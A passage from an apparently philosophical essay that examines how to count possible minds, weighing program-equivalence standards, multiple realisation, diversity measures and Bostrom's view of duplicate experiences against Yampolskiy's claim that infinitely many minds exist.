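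The plan fails if dark energy is constant, because the mind can never cool below the temperature of space. Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, argued that the energy and information a civilisation can recover are finite however the universe expands. They also argued that any finite system must eventually reach its lowest energy state, after which it can do nothing. Freese and Kinney reply that lower states keep becoming available if dark energy fades, though they call this argument speculative. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) reports that Dyson answered the criticism by replacing digital computers with analog ones. It also discusses reversible computing, which in principle uses energy only when it erases information.

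If dark energy does fade, it must fade quickly enough. In one class of models that Freese and Kinney examined, the temperature of space must fall by more than half each time the universe becomes eight times as old.

Recent observations have not settled whether dark energy is fading. The final results of a 20-year galaxy survey do not quite fit the leading theory of cosmology, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026). Researchers had already strengthened the case for weakening dark energy by combining a map of nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars with other measurements. But Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026) reports that a later result moved part of the evidence back towards constant dark energy. Schilling's *Dark energy could be fading* (2026) mentions a remote possibility that the universe will stop expanding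 and collapse. Time would then run out, and only finitely many members of the delay family could finish even one thought.

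## When two programs count as the same mind

A list of programs can contain the same mind many times, so counting minds requires a standard of sameness. Two programs might count as one mind if they have:

1. the same text, meaning the same string of 0s and 1s;
2. the same outputs whenever they receive the same inputs;
3. the same outputs at the same times, when they run on the same kind of machine;
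4. the same algorithm, meaning the same method of getting from inputs to outputs.

A mind keeps receiving inputs as it runs, so "the same inputs" means the same entire sequence of sights, sounds and questions. The table shows how many minds each of Yampolskiy's families contains by each standard. It assumes that the delays in the delay family are idle instructions in the programs.

| Family | Same text | Same outputs | Same outputs at the same times | Same algorithm |
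|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite, or one if the number counts as data |
| Delay | Infinite | One | Infinite | Disputed |
| Sensor | One | One | One | One |

M_5 and M_6 give different answers to one question, what their favourite number is, so they count as different minds under any standard that requires the same outputs. A looser standard could count them as one mind, for example by treating the favourite number as data the algorithm uses rather than as part of the algorithm.

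D_1 and D_9 may answer questions about timing differently, but only because they read different times from a clock. The reading is an input, and D_1 would give D_9's answer if it got the same reading, so the two programs give the same outputs for the same inputs.

The members of the sensor family share one program, so every standard counts them as one mind. One could instead count pairs of program and body. These pairs compute different functions, because B_1 computes its outputs from one reading and B_2 from two.

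A stricter standard can split one mind into several but can never merge two. Programs with the same text produce the same outputs at the same times, and so the same outputs when timing is ignored. A family that is infinite by outputs is therefore also infinite by timed outputs and by text. Only the number family is infinite by outputs, so its count is the most secure of the three.

### One function, endlessly many programs

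A mathematical function assigns an output to each input, and it is computable if some program can work out the outputs. Every computable function has infinitely many programs, because any program can be padded with lines that do nothing. If programs with different text count as different minds, a single mind therefore yields infinitely many, even without varying favourite numbers or delays.

Doubrovinski (2026), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, calls the text standard too strict because adding a comment or a space would make a new program. But he thinks the output standard is too loose. It would count two programs as the same if both find the cheapest set of roads connecting a group of towns, even if one uses a fast method and the other tries every possible set.

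Different artificial neural networks can compute the same function without anyone adding idle lines of code. A network consists of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the products and a constant, applies a fixed "activation function" and passes on the result. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the ways of changing a network's weights without changing its function.

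One way is to reorder the hidden units, which lie between the input and the output. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the output of one hidden layer as a sum with one term per unit:

a₁σ(w₁x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂x + b₂) + …

Here x is the input, σ is the activation function, and w, b and a are a unit's incoming weight, constant and outgoing weight. Swapping two units along with their weights and constants swaps two terms, which leaves the sum unchanged. Ten hidden units can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders. The numbers for each hidden layer multiply, as *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) notes, so two layers of ten units allow about 13 trillion arrangements.

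Rescaling a network's weights can give infinitely many versions with the same output. Many networks use an activation function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Suppose a unit has an incoming weight of 2, an outgoing weight of 5 and a constant of 0. It turns an input of 3 into 6 and contributes 30 to the output. Multiplying the incoming weight by 10 and dividing the outgoing weight by 10 gives weights of 20 and 0.5. The unit then turns 3 into 60 but still contributes 30. Any other positive factor would also work. According to *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026), each hidden unit can have its own factor, but rescaling doesn't work for smoother activation functions such as tanh. In a tanh network, one can instead reverse the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights.

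If such a network were a mind, the text standard would count each of these versions as a separate mind. That is hard to accept, because it implies that a company could make a new mind just by shuffling a model's hidden units before saving the file.

Zhao and colleagues report that, under known conditions, two tanh networks that compute the same function must have the same weights apart from order and signs. Two ReLU networks can compute the same function even when no reordering or rescaling turns one into the other. For example, a ReLU unit that multiplies its input by 0 and adds 0 always outputs 0, and so does one that multiplies its input by 0 and subtracts 1.

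### Ignoring or respecting silent delays

Computer scientists have formal standards for comparing programs as they run. They describe a program as a set of states, connected by steps with labels such as "prints 5". Two programs are *bisimilar* if each can match every step the other takes with a step that has the same label, and can keep doing so from the states those steps lead to. Idle steps have the label "silent", because nobody outside the program can observe them.

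*Weak bisimulation* lets a program skip silent steps when it matches another's moves. If D_1 prints 5 after one idle step and D_9 prints 5 after nine, they match, so the delay family counts as one mind. Under *timed bisimulation*, one program must match each of the other's delays exactly, as Guha and Krishna (2012) explain in *Game Characterizations of Timed Relations for Timed Automata Processes*, so D_1 and D_9 count as different minds. *Checking Timed Bisimilarity with Virtual Clocks* (2024) notes that timed bisimulation is an equivalence relation.

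*Behavioural equivalences for timed systems* (Brengos and Peressotti, 2017) describes two ways to compare programs while skipping silent steps. Weak timed bisimulation adds up the time those steps take, so the delay family still counts as infinitely many minds. Under weak time-abstract bisimulation, any length of time can match any other, so the family counts as one mind.

These definitions are all equally precise, so an engineer would choose between them according to the job. Delays matter when designing a car's airbag, for example, but not when checking a program's arithmetic.

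Guha and Krishna also discuss a one-way relation, which holds if one program does everything another does and never takes longer. The relation ranks the delay family by speed, with D_0 ahead of D_1, D_1 ahead of D_2, and so on, but it does not divide the family into classes because it does not hold in both directions.

### The test for a copied mind

The delay argument works only if a difference in delay makes two programs different minds, but Yampolskiy's test for a copied mind ignores delay. In one version of the test, a third party questions the original and the copy by text and checks whether they "always provide the same answer to any question". A delayed copy such as D_9 would pass, because it knows the same passwords as D_0 and remembers the same dreams, so the test would identify the two as the same mind.

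Yampolskiy limits the examiner to text so that an unusual machine does not bias the result. Speed often depends on the machine, so by the same reasoning the examiner should not time the replies. A very long delay would still make the test impractical, because the examiner might die before the reply arrived.

He also relies on outputs when he says that two minds understand each other if they produce similar outputs from the same inputs, and that two minds able to predict each other perfectly would be identical. D_0 and D_9 can each predict the other's answer by working out its own, but D_9 would finish its prediction after D_0 had replied.

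He could avoid the conflict by saying that delays produce different designs for the same mind. His sentence about delays does mention "mind designs", but he uses it to argue that there are infinitely many *minds*, and with this reply he could no longer count the delay family as infinitely many minds. He could instead add response times to the test. But then a perfect copy of a person on a faster computer would be a different mind, which fits poorly with his view that the same mind can move between different materials.

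Passing the test would not even prove that two minds always have the same outputs, because no examiner can ask every question. Zhao and colleagues describe changes to a network's weights that preserve its outputs on a chosen set of inputs but may alter them on other inputs. A copy with such changes could match the original on every question the examiner asked and still differ on the next one.

### Whether two programs share an algorithm

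Functionalists may want to compare how programs work as well as what they output, perhaps by asking whether they run the same algorithm. But Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?* that no equivalence relation captures what people mean by "same algorithm".

One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others exactly. One version divides repeatedly, using each remainder as the next divisor. For 48 and 18, dividing 48 by 18 leaves 12, dividing 18 by 12 leaves 6, and dividing 12 by 6 leaves nothing, so the answer is 6. Another version keeps subtracting the smaller number from the larger, so 48 and 18 become 30 and 18, then 12 and 18, then 12 and 6, and finally 6 and 6.

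The subtraction and division versions could be two algorithms, since subtraction takes more steps and a child who cannot yet divide could use it. But people usually give the division version when asked what Euclid's algorithm is, even though Euclid described the subtraction version. This suggests that they see the two as the same. Another version, which people also call Euclid's algorithm, replaces the remainder with the distance to the nearest multiple. The multiple of 18 nearest to 48 is 54, which is 6 away, and 6 divides 18 exactly, so this version finds the answer without producing the remainder 12.

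The example is a problem for a list of Turing machine programs like Yampolskiy's. If a Turing machine stores numbers as rows of tally marks, the natural way to divide is by repeated subtraction, so the division and subtraction versions can be the same program. Anyone who thinks they are different algorithms must say that this one program expresses both.

Blass and colleagues think that whether two programs are the same algorithm depends partly on what one wants the algorithm for. Suppose a program uses the result of one calculation in another. It can store the whole intermediate result, or save memory by recalculating each character when needed, which takes longer. The difference is minor on a computer with time and memory to spare, but under strict limits the two methods are different algorithms. The delay in D_9 likewise matters to someone who has to run it, but not to a mathematician who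 wants to know how it solves problems.

Fixing one judge and one purpose may not be enough either. Blass sorts his students' exam papers by dividing them into small stacks, inserting each paper into its place within a stack, and then merging the stacks in pairs. If each stack held one paper, he would only merge, and the method would be mergesort, a standard algorithm. If one stack held every paper, he would only insert, and the method would be insertion sort, which most people regard as a different algorithm. But a slight change in stack size seems too minor to create a new algorithm. A chain of minor changes therefore connects two different algorithms, so "same algorithm" is not transitive.

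Blass and colleagues considered only programs that do not interact with anything while they run. Minds do interact, but including interactive programs does not make a satisfactory standard easier to find, because a standard for all programs would also have to work for those that do not interact.

Yanofsky (2010), in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, defines an algorithm as the set of all programs that implement it. He compares it to a fraction, which can be written with many pairs of numbers, such as 3/5 and 6/10. By his rules, two programs are essentially the same if they differ only in the order of two unrelated tasks, or if one repeats a task ten times in a loop while the other loops nine times and then does the task once more. So far his definition covers only a restricted class of programs.

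Yanofsky and Blass and colleagues disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Yanofsky says that whether two programs are essentially the same is a subjective decision, and that different purposes may call for different rules. Blass and colleagues quote him on this to support their own view. Yanofsky still thinks a precise rule is worth having, even if it does not match everyone's intuitions.

Bergstra and Middelburg (2014), in *On Algorithmic Equivalence of Instruction Sequences for Computing Bit String Functions*, argue that disagreement over whether two programs are the same algorithm is weak evidence that no precise definition is possible, because people are bound to disagree until someone gives one. They define "same algorithm" for programs that can only read and set single bits, jump forward and stop. Under their definition, renumbering the bits that hold intermediate results doesn't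 change the algorithm, and neither does swapping two instructions whose order never matters.

Under Bergstra and Middelburg's definition, programs with the same algorithm always take the same number of steps, not counting jumps. A delay made of idle jumps therefore leaves the algorithm unchanged, but a delay made of pointless readings of a bit creates a new one. They are not sure this is right, and they list superfluous instructions among the "doubtful cases". The delay family consists almost entirely of such instructions.

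### Why "similar enough" does not produce a count

A looser rule, which counts two minds as one when they are similar enough, can fail to be transitive. Suppose two members of the delay family count as the same mind if their delays differ by at most 1 nanosecond. Then D_1 is the same mind as D_2, and D_2 is the same mind as D_3, but D_1 is not the same mind as D_3. The rule therefore does not divide the minds into classes that one could count.

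Grouping the minds D_1 to D_4 by similarity can give different totals. They could form two groups, with D_1 and D_2 in one and D_3 and D_4 in the other, or three groups, with D_2 and D_3 together and the other two alone. In both arrangements, every group contains only minds similar enough to count as the same, and merging any two groups would break that condition.

One remedy is to count two minds as the same whenever a chain of similar minds links them, but this makes the whole delay family one mind, because each member is similar enough to the next.

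Another remedy is to draw fixed boundaries. Guha and Krishna define an *interval bisimulation*, in which a delay of 1.2 can match a delay of 1.8 because both lie between 1 and 2. This rule is transitive, but its boundaries are arbitrary. Delays of 1.9 and 2.1 do not match, even though they are closer together than 1.2 and 1.8.

We can still use a tolerance to find the largest number of minds we could pick with no two similar enough to count as the same. Among D_1 to D_4, that number is two. For the whole delay family it is infinite, since D_1, D_3, D_5 and so on all differ by at least 2 nanoseconds.

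### A distance between programs for the same function

Doubrovinski measures the difference between two programs by how hard it is to turn one into the other. He considers rewriting rules that accept any program and return a program that computes the same function. The complexity of a rule is, roughly, the number of bits in the shortest program that describes it. To get from program i to program j, one applies a chain of rules s₁, s₂, …, sₙ. The distance is the complexity of the hardest rule in the chain, for whichever chain makes this smallest:

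d(i, j) = the smallest possible value of max(K(s₁), …, K(sₙ))

K stands for complexity. The number of rules in the chain makes no difference.

Each rule has to work on every program, because otherwise all distances would be small. One could type program j into program i as a comment, one character at a time, and then flip a switch that activates the comment and deactivates the old program. Typing the comment takes only simple rules, but a rule that flipped the switch in every program would change what many of them compute. An acceptable rule has to contain information about which programs are safe to switch, and this makes it complex.

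Small differences do not add up under this measure. If j is within distance r of i, and k is within distance r of j, joining the two chains introduces no harder rule, so k is within distance r of i. This makes "within distance r" transitive. The distance from i to j can differ by a small constant from the distance from j to i, but requiring both to be at most r gives an equivalence relation.

Doubrovinski proves that programs for the same function can be arbitrarily far apart. Suppose no two were further apart than some number C. Only finitely many rules have a complexity of C or less, so a procedure could list every program for the function, and no others, by starting from one and applying those rules in every possible order. But a theorem related to Rice's shows that no procedure can produce such a list, so there is no maximum distance.

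A small extension of his proof shows that, for any r, the programs for one function fall into infinitely many classes. If there were finitely many, the procedure could start from one member of each class and would again list every program for that function. By this standard, what counts as one mind when judged by its outputs counts as infinitely many.

The delay family does not supply those classes. Doubrovinski does not discuss delayed minds, but his definition can be applied to them. Let D_0 be the original program, and let D_k be the same program with a label at the front that tells the machine to take k idle steps after each working step. One rule raises the label by 1, and gives the label 1 to any program without one. This rule is acceptable because idle steps never change an output. It turns D_0 into D_1, D_1 into D_2, and so on. A second rule reverses this by lowering the label by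 1 and removing it when it reaches 0.

Neither rule contains k, so each rule's complexity is the same for every k. If c is the larger of the two complexities, every member of the delay family is within distance c of every other, however long their delays. If r is at least c, the whole family is in one class.

The distance has limits as a standard for minds. It is defined only between programs that compute the same function, so it cannot compare M_5 with M_6. Doubrovinski also proves that, for any function with infinitely many inputs, no procedure can even roughly estimate the distances, including one that could determine whether any given program ever stops.

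Two programs can also be a large distance apart and still think the same way. In one of his constructions, which allows only one rule rather than a chain, a program computes the usual function but also checks whether more than m programs up to a certain length ever stop. If it found more, it would start giving wrong answers. He sets m to the exact number that stop, so this never happens. Turning the ordinary program into this one takes a complex rule, because the rule has to supply m, which has no short description. A mind with such a check would think exactly as the original does, except for running the check, which never has any effect.

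## Whether the differences are large enough to matter

The triviality objection is that Yampolskiy's endless list of minds contains almost no variety. Suppose a publisher keeps reprinting a novel, changing only the number printed on page 212 each time. Every printing is distinct, but nobody would say that the publisher had produced endlessly many novels. Someone who raises this objection can still grant that programs are minds, and even that M_5 and M_6 are two different minds.

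Yampolskiy's own description of human minds gives the objection some support. He calls them very homogeneous, and the differences between them "trivial" in the context of all possible designs. Yet two people differ in their memories, skills, friends and often their language, while M_5 and M_6 differ in one number. If the differences between people are trivial, so is the difference between M_5 and M_6, and his proof that the range of minds is infinite depends on differences like that.

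He can answer that the full range also includes minds very unlike ours, which make human differences look small. He points to the "incredible richness and diversity" of the artificial minds engineers have already designed, from simulations of neurons to systems that manipulate symbols. That answer is reasonable, but the variety comes entirely from his survey of designs and not from the three constructions.

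Published replies to the three constructions are hard to find. When Seeds of Science invited readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to review the manuscript, nobody commented on the post. Anyone who objects that the differences are too small to matter therefore has to draw on general work about similarity and difference. Whether the objection succeeds depends on why one is comparing minds, because that determines which differences are important.

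### Differences of quantity and of structure

Sloman, whose 1984 paper began the project that Yampolskiy continues, distinguished differences of quantity from differences of structure. Doubling a calculator's speed changes only a quantity, while giving it a memory, so that it can use one result in a later sum, changes its structure. Structural differences help explain why Sloman thought the space of minds has discontinuities, since a programmer can make a delay slightly longer but cannot add half an instruction.

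Nearly every step along Yampolskiy's families changes only a quantity, but a few early steps also make new methods possible. A mind with one thermometer may be unable to tell if the thermometer is broken. With two, it can notice that they disagree but can't tell which one is wrong. With three, it can trust the two that agree. A 901st thermometer only makes this method slightly more reliable.

The number family has a similar break when the favourite number no longer fits in the memory set aside for it. A programmer could fix this by having the program claim more memory whenever it needs it. That changes the program's structure, but the same change works for all later members. In the delay family, D_1 adds an instruction to wait that D_0 lacks, and later members differ only in the length of the wait. An infinite family may therefore contain only a few structures.

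*The Foundations of Psychology* is also about structure. Its subject is all possible organisations for minds, rather than the theories of modern psychologists. M_5 and M_900 have the same organisation, so someone interested in possible organisations would have no reason to study both.

Structure is only a rough guide to importance, however. Adding unused code to a program changes its structure but not what it does. A large enough change in quantity can also matter a great deal. A mind that can remember only ten words could not follow this paragraph, even if it were organised exactly like one that remembers ten thousand.

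### Corkscrews and different ways of doing a job

Philosophers have debated which differences matter in work on multiple realisation, the idea that physically different systems can have the same kind of mental state. In 1967 Hilary Putnam used this idea to argue against the theory that every kind of mental state is identical to some kind of brain state. Humans and octopuses both seem to feel pain, but their nervous systems are very different.

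The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* describes an objection that Lawrence Shapiro raised in 2000. Two corkscrews that differ only in colour remove corks in the same way. So do two corkscrews of the same design, one made of steel and the other of aluminium, because both metals are rigid enough for the job. A spring mousetrap and a glue trap, however, catch mice in different ways.

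Shapiro and Thomas Polger later developed this point into a rule. As they argue in the Blog of the APA's *on multiple realization* (2017), anyone who uses multiple realisation to reject the identity of mind and brain owes an account of the similarities and differences involved. Their own account has four conditions. Things of types A and B realise the same kind in different ways if:

1. one science classifies them as the same kind of thing;
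2. another science classifies them as different kinds;
3. the features that lead the second science to separate them are among those that lead the first to group them together;
4. the variation that the second science finds between them is greater than the individual differences that the first science already recognises.

The third condition excludes the coloured corkscrews, because colour plays no part in making something a corkscrew. Polger and Shapiro say the two things have to be "differently the same". According to The Brains Blog's *The Multiple Realization Book*, they wanted a rule to pick out only the differences that create at least an apparent problem for brain-based theories of the mind. The rule is easy to apply to the three families, although they did not design it for counting possible minds.

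If the job of D_1 and D_9 is to give correct answers, however late, the idle steps contribute nothing to it, and the delay is as irrelevant as a corkscrew's colour is to pulling corks. If their job is to answer within two seconds, D_9 may be too slow to do it, in which case the two minds don't do the same job. Neither case is an example of two minds doing the same job in different ways.

Shapiro turns this pattern into a general dilemma. If two things share the properties that matter for a job, they do it the same way. If they share few of those properties, few interesting laws will be true of both. All mousetraps can catch mice, for example, but he calls laws of this sort "numbingly dull".

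The same is true of the number family. M_5 and M_6 plan a journey the same way because neither uses its favourite number to do so, but they give different answers when asked for that number.

The sensor family comes closer to passing. Suppose one mind averages the readings of four thermometers, and another has a single thermometer that is twice as accurate. They can achieve the same accuracy by different means, as the rule requires. But they do not belong to the same sensor family, because a family's thermometers are all of the same quality and its members differ in accuracy.

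Ken Aizawa, who defends multiple realisation, draws attention to cases in which one change compensates for another and the result is exactly the same. A mind that took half as many steps as D_0, but twice as long over each, would finish every task at the same time as D_0. Yampolskiy's constructions change one thing at a time, so there is no second change to compensate for the first.

Polger and Shapiro apply their rule strictly. In one experiment, researchers rerouted the nerves from the eyes of developing ferrets to a part of the brain that normally handles sound. The ferrets could see, but they did worse on visual tests than ordinary ferrets. Polger and Shapiro concluded that the two groups had different visual abilities, rather than one ability realised in two ways. They would presumably treat a slowed-down mind the same way if speed were part of the ability in question.

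Critics have asked who decides which differences are relevant. Polger and Shapiro rely on how scientists classify things, but Danny Booth points out that many scientists regard the classification of mental states as a question for philosophers. Mark Couch adds that scientists in the same field can disagree. Polger and Shapiro reply that scientific classifications are evidence of real distinctions, and are fallible like other scientific evidence. This reply is less helpful for possible minds, because no established science classifies them. Yampolskiy proposes founding one, which he calls intellectology.

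Even the rule's inventors seem to have had trouble applying it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in 2012 they rejected a standard example, the camera-like eyes of humans and the compound eyes of insects, partly because the two respond to different ranges of light. In their 2016 book, they accepted the same example as a genuine case.

The rule is also limited in what it can show. Yampolskiy could accept that every member of the number family thinks in the same way and still say that the family has infinitely many members, just as a drawer with a red corkscrew and a blue one contains two corkscrews.

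### What one mind reveals about another

A difference may also be unimportant because it doesn't help to predict or explain what a mind does. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined a pedestrian who sees a car accident, rushes to a telephone and dials 9, then 1. Anyone who knows that the US emergency number is 911 can predict that the next digit will be 1. A record of the pedestrian's nerve signals and muscle movements would be a poor basis for this prediction, because people can learn the number and notice an accident in countless physically different ways.

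M_5 and M_900 would both dial 1. A psychologist could also ignore their favourite numbers, except in the rare cases where the numbers affect what they do.

Colin Klein thinks that discoveries about some members of a genuine scientific kind should carry over to the others. He points out that steel and glass can both be brittle, but few discoveries about brittle steel are true of brittle glass. The number family meets Klein's standard extremely well. If a psychologist discovered how M_5 makes plans, or which arguments persuade it, the same would be true of M_900. This is a good reason to treat the family as one kind of mind with many members.

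Whether the differences between minds seem large enough to matter depends on how much detail one uses to describe them. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale object that philosophers who defend multiple realisation often describe mental states coarsely and brain states finely. Humans and octopuses share the state of pain if it is described loosely enough, but their brains have little in common when described in detail. Bechtel and Mundale think this mismatch disappears if one describes both with the same level of detail.

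Yampolskiy faces a similar complaint. He uses a very fine level of detail when he counts M_5 and M_6 as two minds, but a coarse one when he calls human minds homogeneous. If he used the fine level throughout, there would be infinitely many minds, but human minds would be extremely varied. At the coarse level, human minds are much alike, but so are all the minds in the number family.

Researchers who measure behaviour have to make the same choice. *Mapping Intelligence*, by Bhatnagar, Alexandrova and colleagues, proposes an "atlas" that would compare humans, other animals and AI systems. It would classify minds mainly by behaviour, and consider similarities of form or function only as far as they affect behaviour. One example plots human children, chimpanzees and orangutans by their scores on tests of physical reasoning and tests of social skills.

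M_5 and M_6 would get the same scores on such tests, so they would share a point on the plot. D_1 and D_9 would also share a point if the tests had no time limit. But Bhatnagar and colleagues want users to be able to combine behaviour with other traits, including computational effort, and D_9's extra steps would then separate it from D_1. A user could even add favourite numbers as a dimension, which would spread the number family along an endless line. The atlas could display any of these comparisons, but the user would have to decide which were worth making.

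### An effective number of designs

Ecologists have a similar problem when they measure biodiversity. A wood with ten species of oak seems less diverse than one with an oak, a fern, a fox and seven other very different species, though both have ten species. In "Measuring Diversity: The Importance of Species Similarity" (2012), Tom Leinster and Christina Cobbold proposed a measure that accounts for this by giving each pair of species a similarity score from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical).

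One version of the measure is 1 divided by the average similarity between two individuals picked at random. This gives the *effective number* of species. A wood with an effective number of 3 is as diverse as one with three equally common species that have nothing in common.

The same calculation works for mind designs. Suppose there are n equally common designs, and any two different designs have similarity s. Two random picks have a 1 in n chance of being the same design, with a similarity of 1. Otherwise their similarity is s. The average is therefore (1 + (n − 1)s)/n, and the effective number of designs is:

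n / (1 + (n − 1)s)

If the designs have nothing in common, s is 0 and the effective number is n. If s is greater than 0, the effective number cannot exceed 1/s, however many designs there are.

| Similarity (s) | 2 designs | 10 designs | 1,000 designs | Limit as designs are added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
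| 0.99 | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.010 | 1.01 |

At a similarity of 0.99, an endless family is only about as varied as 1.01 completely different designs. This puts the triviality objection into numbers, but the result depends entirely on s, and the formula doesn't determine how s should be measured. Suppose the similarity of two minds is the share of test questions they answer in the same way. If one question out of 100 is about their favourite number, any two members of the number family have a similarity of 0.99. With 10,000 questions, the similarity rises to 0.9999. If the favourite number is the only question, the similarity is 0, and the effective number grows without limit as members are added.

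The delay family shows how much the choice can matter. D_1 is much closer to D_2 than to D_1000, so one could say that similarity falls by 1% for every extra nanosecond of difference. D_1 and D_2 would then score 0.99, and D_1 and D_3 about 0.98. On this measure, a million equally common members have an effective number of about 5,000, and that number grows without limit as more members are added.

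One could instead compare minds by the ratio of their speeds, so that a mind half as fast as another has a similarity of 0.5 to it. As the family grows, the average similarity of two random members then approaches one half, and the effective number approaches 2. The same endless family therefore contains either unlimited variety or about two designs' worth, depending on the measure. The ratio is better if one cares about how much work a mind gets done compared with its rivals, and the difference in nanoseconds is better if a fixed number of seconds matters.

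Applying an ecological measure to minds is only an illustration. Possible designs have no population to count, as the oaks in a wood do, so treating them as equally common is an assumption. That assumption can't hold for a whole infinite family, because infinitely many equal shares cannot add up to one. The limits in the table describe what happens as finite families grow larger.

### Whether a near-copy is another subject

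Similarity matters much less when the question is who can suffer. A doctor with two patients in pain would treat both, even if they differed only in their favourite number.

In "Quantity of Experience" (2006), which Yampolskiy cites, Bostrom considers the extreme case in which two brains are in exactly the same conscious state. On the view he calls Unification, there is only one experience, with two physical bases, while on the view he calls Duplication, there are two experiences that are exactly alike.

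Bostrom argues for Duplication partly on moral grounds. The universe may be so large that every possible human experience occurs somewhere. If Unification were true, preventing someone's pain would then make no difference to which experiences exist, because an exactly similar pain would still occur elsewhere. He finds this unacceptable, since it clearly matters whether we cause or prevent pain here. Someone who rejects Duplication could reply that we have duties to the people around us, whatever the total number of experiences, but would then need another way to explain why the number of sufferers matters.

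If Bostrom is right, two running copies of M_5 have as many experiences between them as one M_5 and one M_6. Running a second machine adds a second subject even if its favourite number is the same, and changing the number does not make that subject count for more. The moral question is therefore a poor fit for Yampolskiy's argument, which concerns possible designs that nobody has to run.

If Unification is true, a tiny difference between two minds can determine whether there is one experience or two, but only while it affects what they are experiencing. Suppose M_5 and M_6 run side by side in identical surroundings and neither is thinking about numbers. If their conscious states are exactly alike, Unification implies that there is only one experience. When someone asks both minds for their favourite number, M_5 thinks of 5 and M_6 thinks of 6, so there are then two experiences.

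The idea of a fractional mind, which Yampolskiy mentions, comes from the same paper. Bostrom considers computers that have unreliable parts or do some of their work in parallel, and concludes that some of them could contain a fraction of an experience in addition to a complete one. These fractions depend on how a machine carries out a computation, not on how closely one mind resembles another. So if M_5 and M_6 run on separate, reliable machines, his argument gives no reason to count M_6 as less than a whole mind, even though it is a near-copy of M_5.

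Current AI systems make counting subjects less hypothetical. One company can run the same language model for millions of users at once. In "What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models" (2025), Chalmers asks what a user is talking to. Candidates include the model itself, a copy running on particular hardware, and something that exists only for the length of a conversation. A million conversations involve one subject if the subject is the model, but a million subjects if each conversation has its own. Subjects are also hard to count by hardware, because one chip may work on many conversations at once, and many chips may share the work of a single conversation. Derek Shiller discusses this problem in "How Many Digital Minds Can Dance on the Streaming Multiprocessors of a GPU Cluster?" (2025).

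Two conversations with the same model, such as one about tax and one about grief, can differ much more than M_5 and M_6 do. But the disagreement over how many subjects there are would remain even if the conversations were word for word the same, so a measure of similarity could not resolve it.

### Why a defender can keep the infinite count

Yampolskiy's defenders can reply that he claims only that the set of minds is infinite, not that it is varied. Whole numbers as close as 1,000,000 and 1,000,001 still count separately, and so do M_5 and M_6 if they are two minds, however similar. The triviality objection is therefore an objection to the importance of the conclusion, not to the proof.

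A defender can also point out that small differences sometimes have large effects. Suppose each member of the number family uses its favourite number as a password. M_41 can open a safe that M_42 cannot, although their numbers differ by a single digit. Similarly, if two minds have slightly different delays, one can meet a deadline that the other misses, as in the lorry example. For any two members of either family, there is a possible lock or deadline with which one would succeed and the other would fail.

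This is true, but one lock separates only the mind that can open it from the rest of the whole number family. A thousand locks with different codes divide the family into 1,001 groups, one of which is still infinite. A single deadline likewise divides the delay family into the minds that meet it and those that miss it. Separating every member from every other requires infinitely many locks or deadlines, or a question with infinitely many possible answers, such as "What is your favourite number?"

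The importance of the difference also comes from the situation, not from the minds. If someone resets the safe to open for 42, M_42 gains the advantage that M_41 had, although neither mind has changed. The defender has therefore shown that any difference *could* matter. This is also true of the misprinted novels, since a spy might use the wrong page number as a code.

The objection would be much weaker against an infinite family in which later minds could solve problems that earlier ones could not, even with unlimited time. None of Yampolskiy's three constructions guarantees this.

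## Infinite families whose members differ in ability

Computer scientists have proved that there are infinite families of machines in which every member can do something that no earlier member can. Their theorems vary a machine's memory, its running time or the number of heads it reads with, which roughly correspond to the knowledge, speed and sensors that Yampolskiy varies. None of the papers presents these results as an argument about how many minds there are, and most of the machines are far too simple to be minds. But the theorems show what condition an infinite family must meet to avoid the triviality objection.

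### Memory for counting

A finite-state machine has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. It reads a string one symbol at a time, and each symbol can move it to a different state. The state it ends in determines whether it outputs yes or no. Three states are enough to check whether a string's length is a multiple of 3. The machine moves through them in a cycle, one state per symbol, and outputs yes if it ends in the state where it started.

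Two states are not enough. Given strings of 0, 1 and 2 symbols, a two-state machine must end in the same state for at least two of them, say those with 1 and 2 symbols. Adding one more symbol to each gives lengths of 2 and 3, but the machine still ends in the same state for both, so it gives both the same answer, and one answer is wrong.

The same reasoning shows that checking for multiples of m takes exactly m states. With fewer, two strings of different lengths from 0 to m − 1 lead to the same state. Adding enough symbols to bring the longer string up to m leaves the shorter one at a length that is not a multiple of m. *Nondeterminism makes unary 1-limited automata concise* (2025) gives a more general rule for strings of one repeated letter. If the right answers repeat every C symbols and no more often, the smallest machine that reads the string once from left to right has C states.

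Each extra state therefore makes a new task possible. But a machine that checks for multiples of 4 cannot also check for multiples of 3, so this is a family of specialists. To check for multiples of every number from 1 to m, a machine needs as many states as the smallest number divisible by all of them. That is 12 states when m is 4, 60 when m is 5, and 2,520 when m is 10. Raising m does not always add an ability, since the machine with 60 states can already recognise multiples of 6, which are the multiples of both 2 and 3. Raising m to a new prime always does, and there are infinitely many primes, so this family is infinite.

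The number of states a task needs also depends on the type of machine. Ambainis and Freivalds showed in *1-way quantum finite automata* that a quantum machine can check whether the length of its input is a multiple of a prime p with a number of states that grows only as the logarithm of p. An ordinary machine needs p states, even if it can make random choices.

The counters differ in ability only because each has a fixed memory. A program with unlimited memory could write down the string's length and divide it by any m. Yampolskiy assumes a universal Turing machine with unlimited memory, so a single program could do everything the whole family of counters can.

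### Predictors with blind spots

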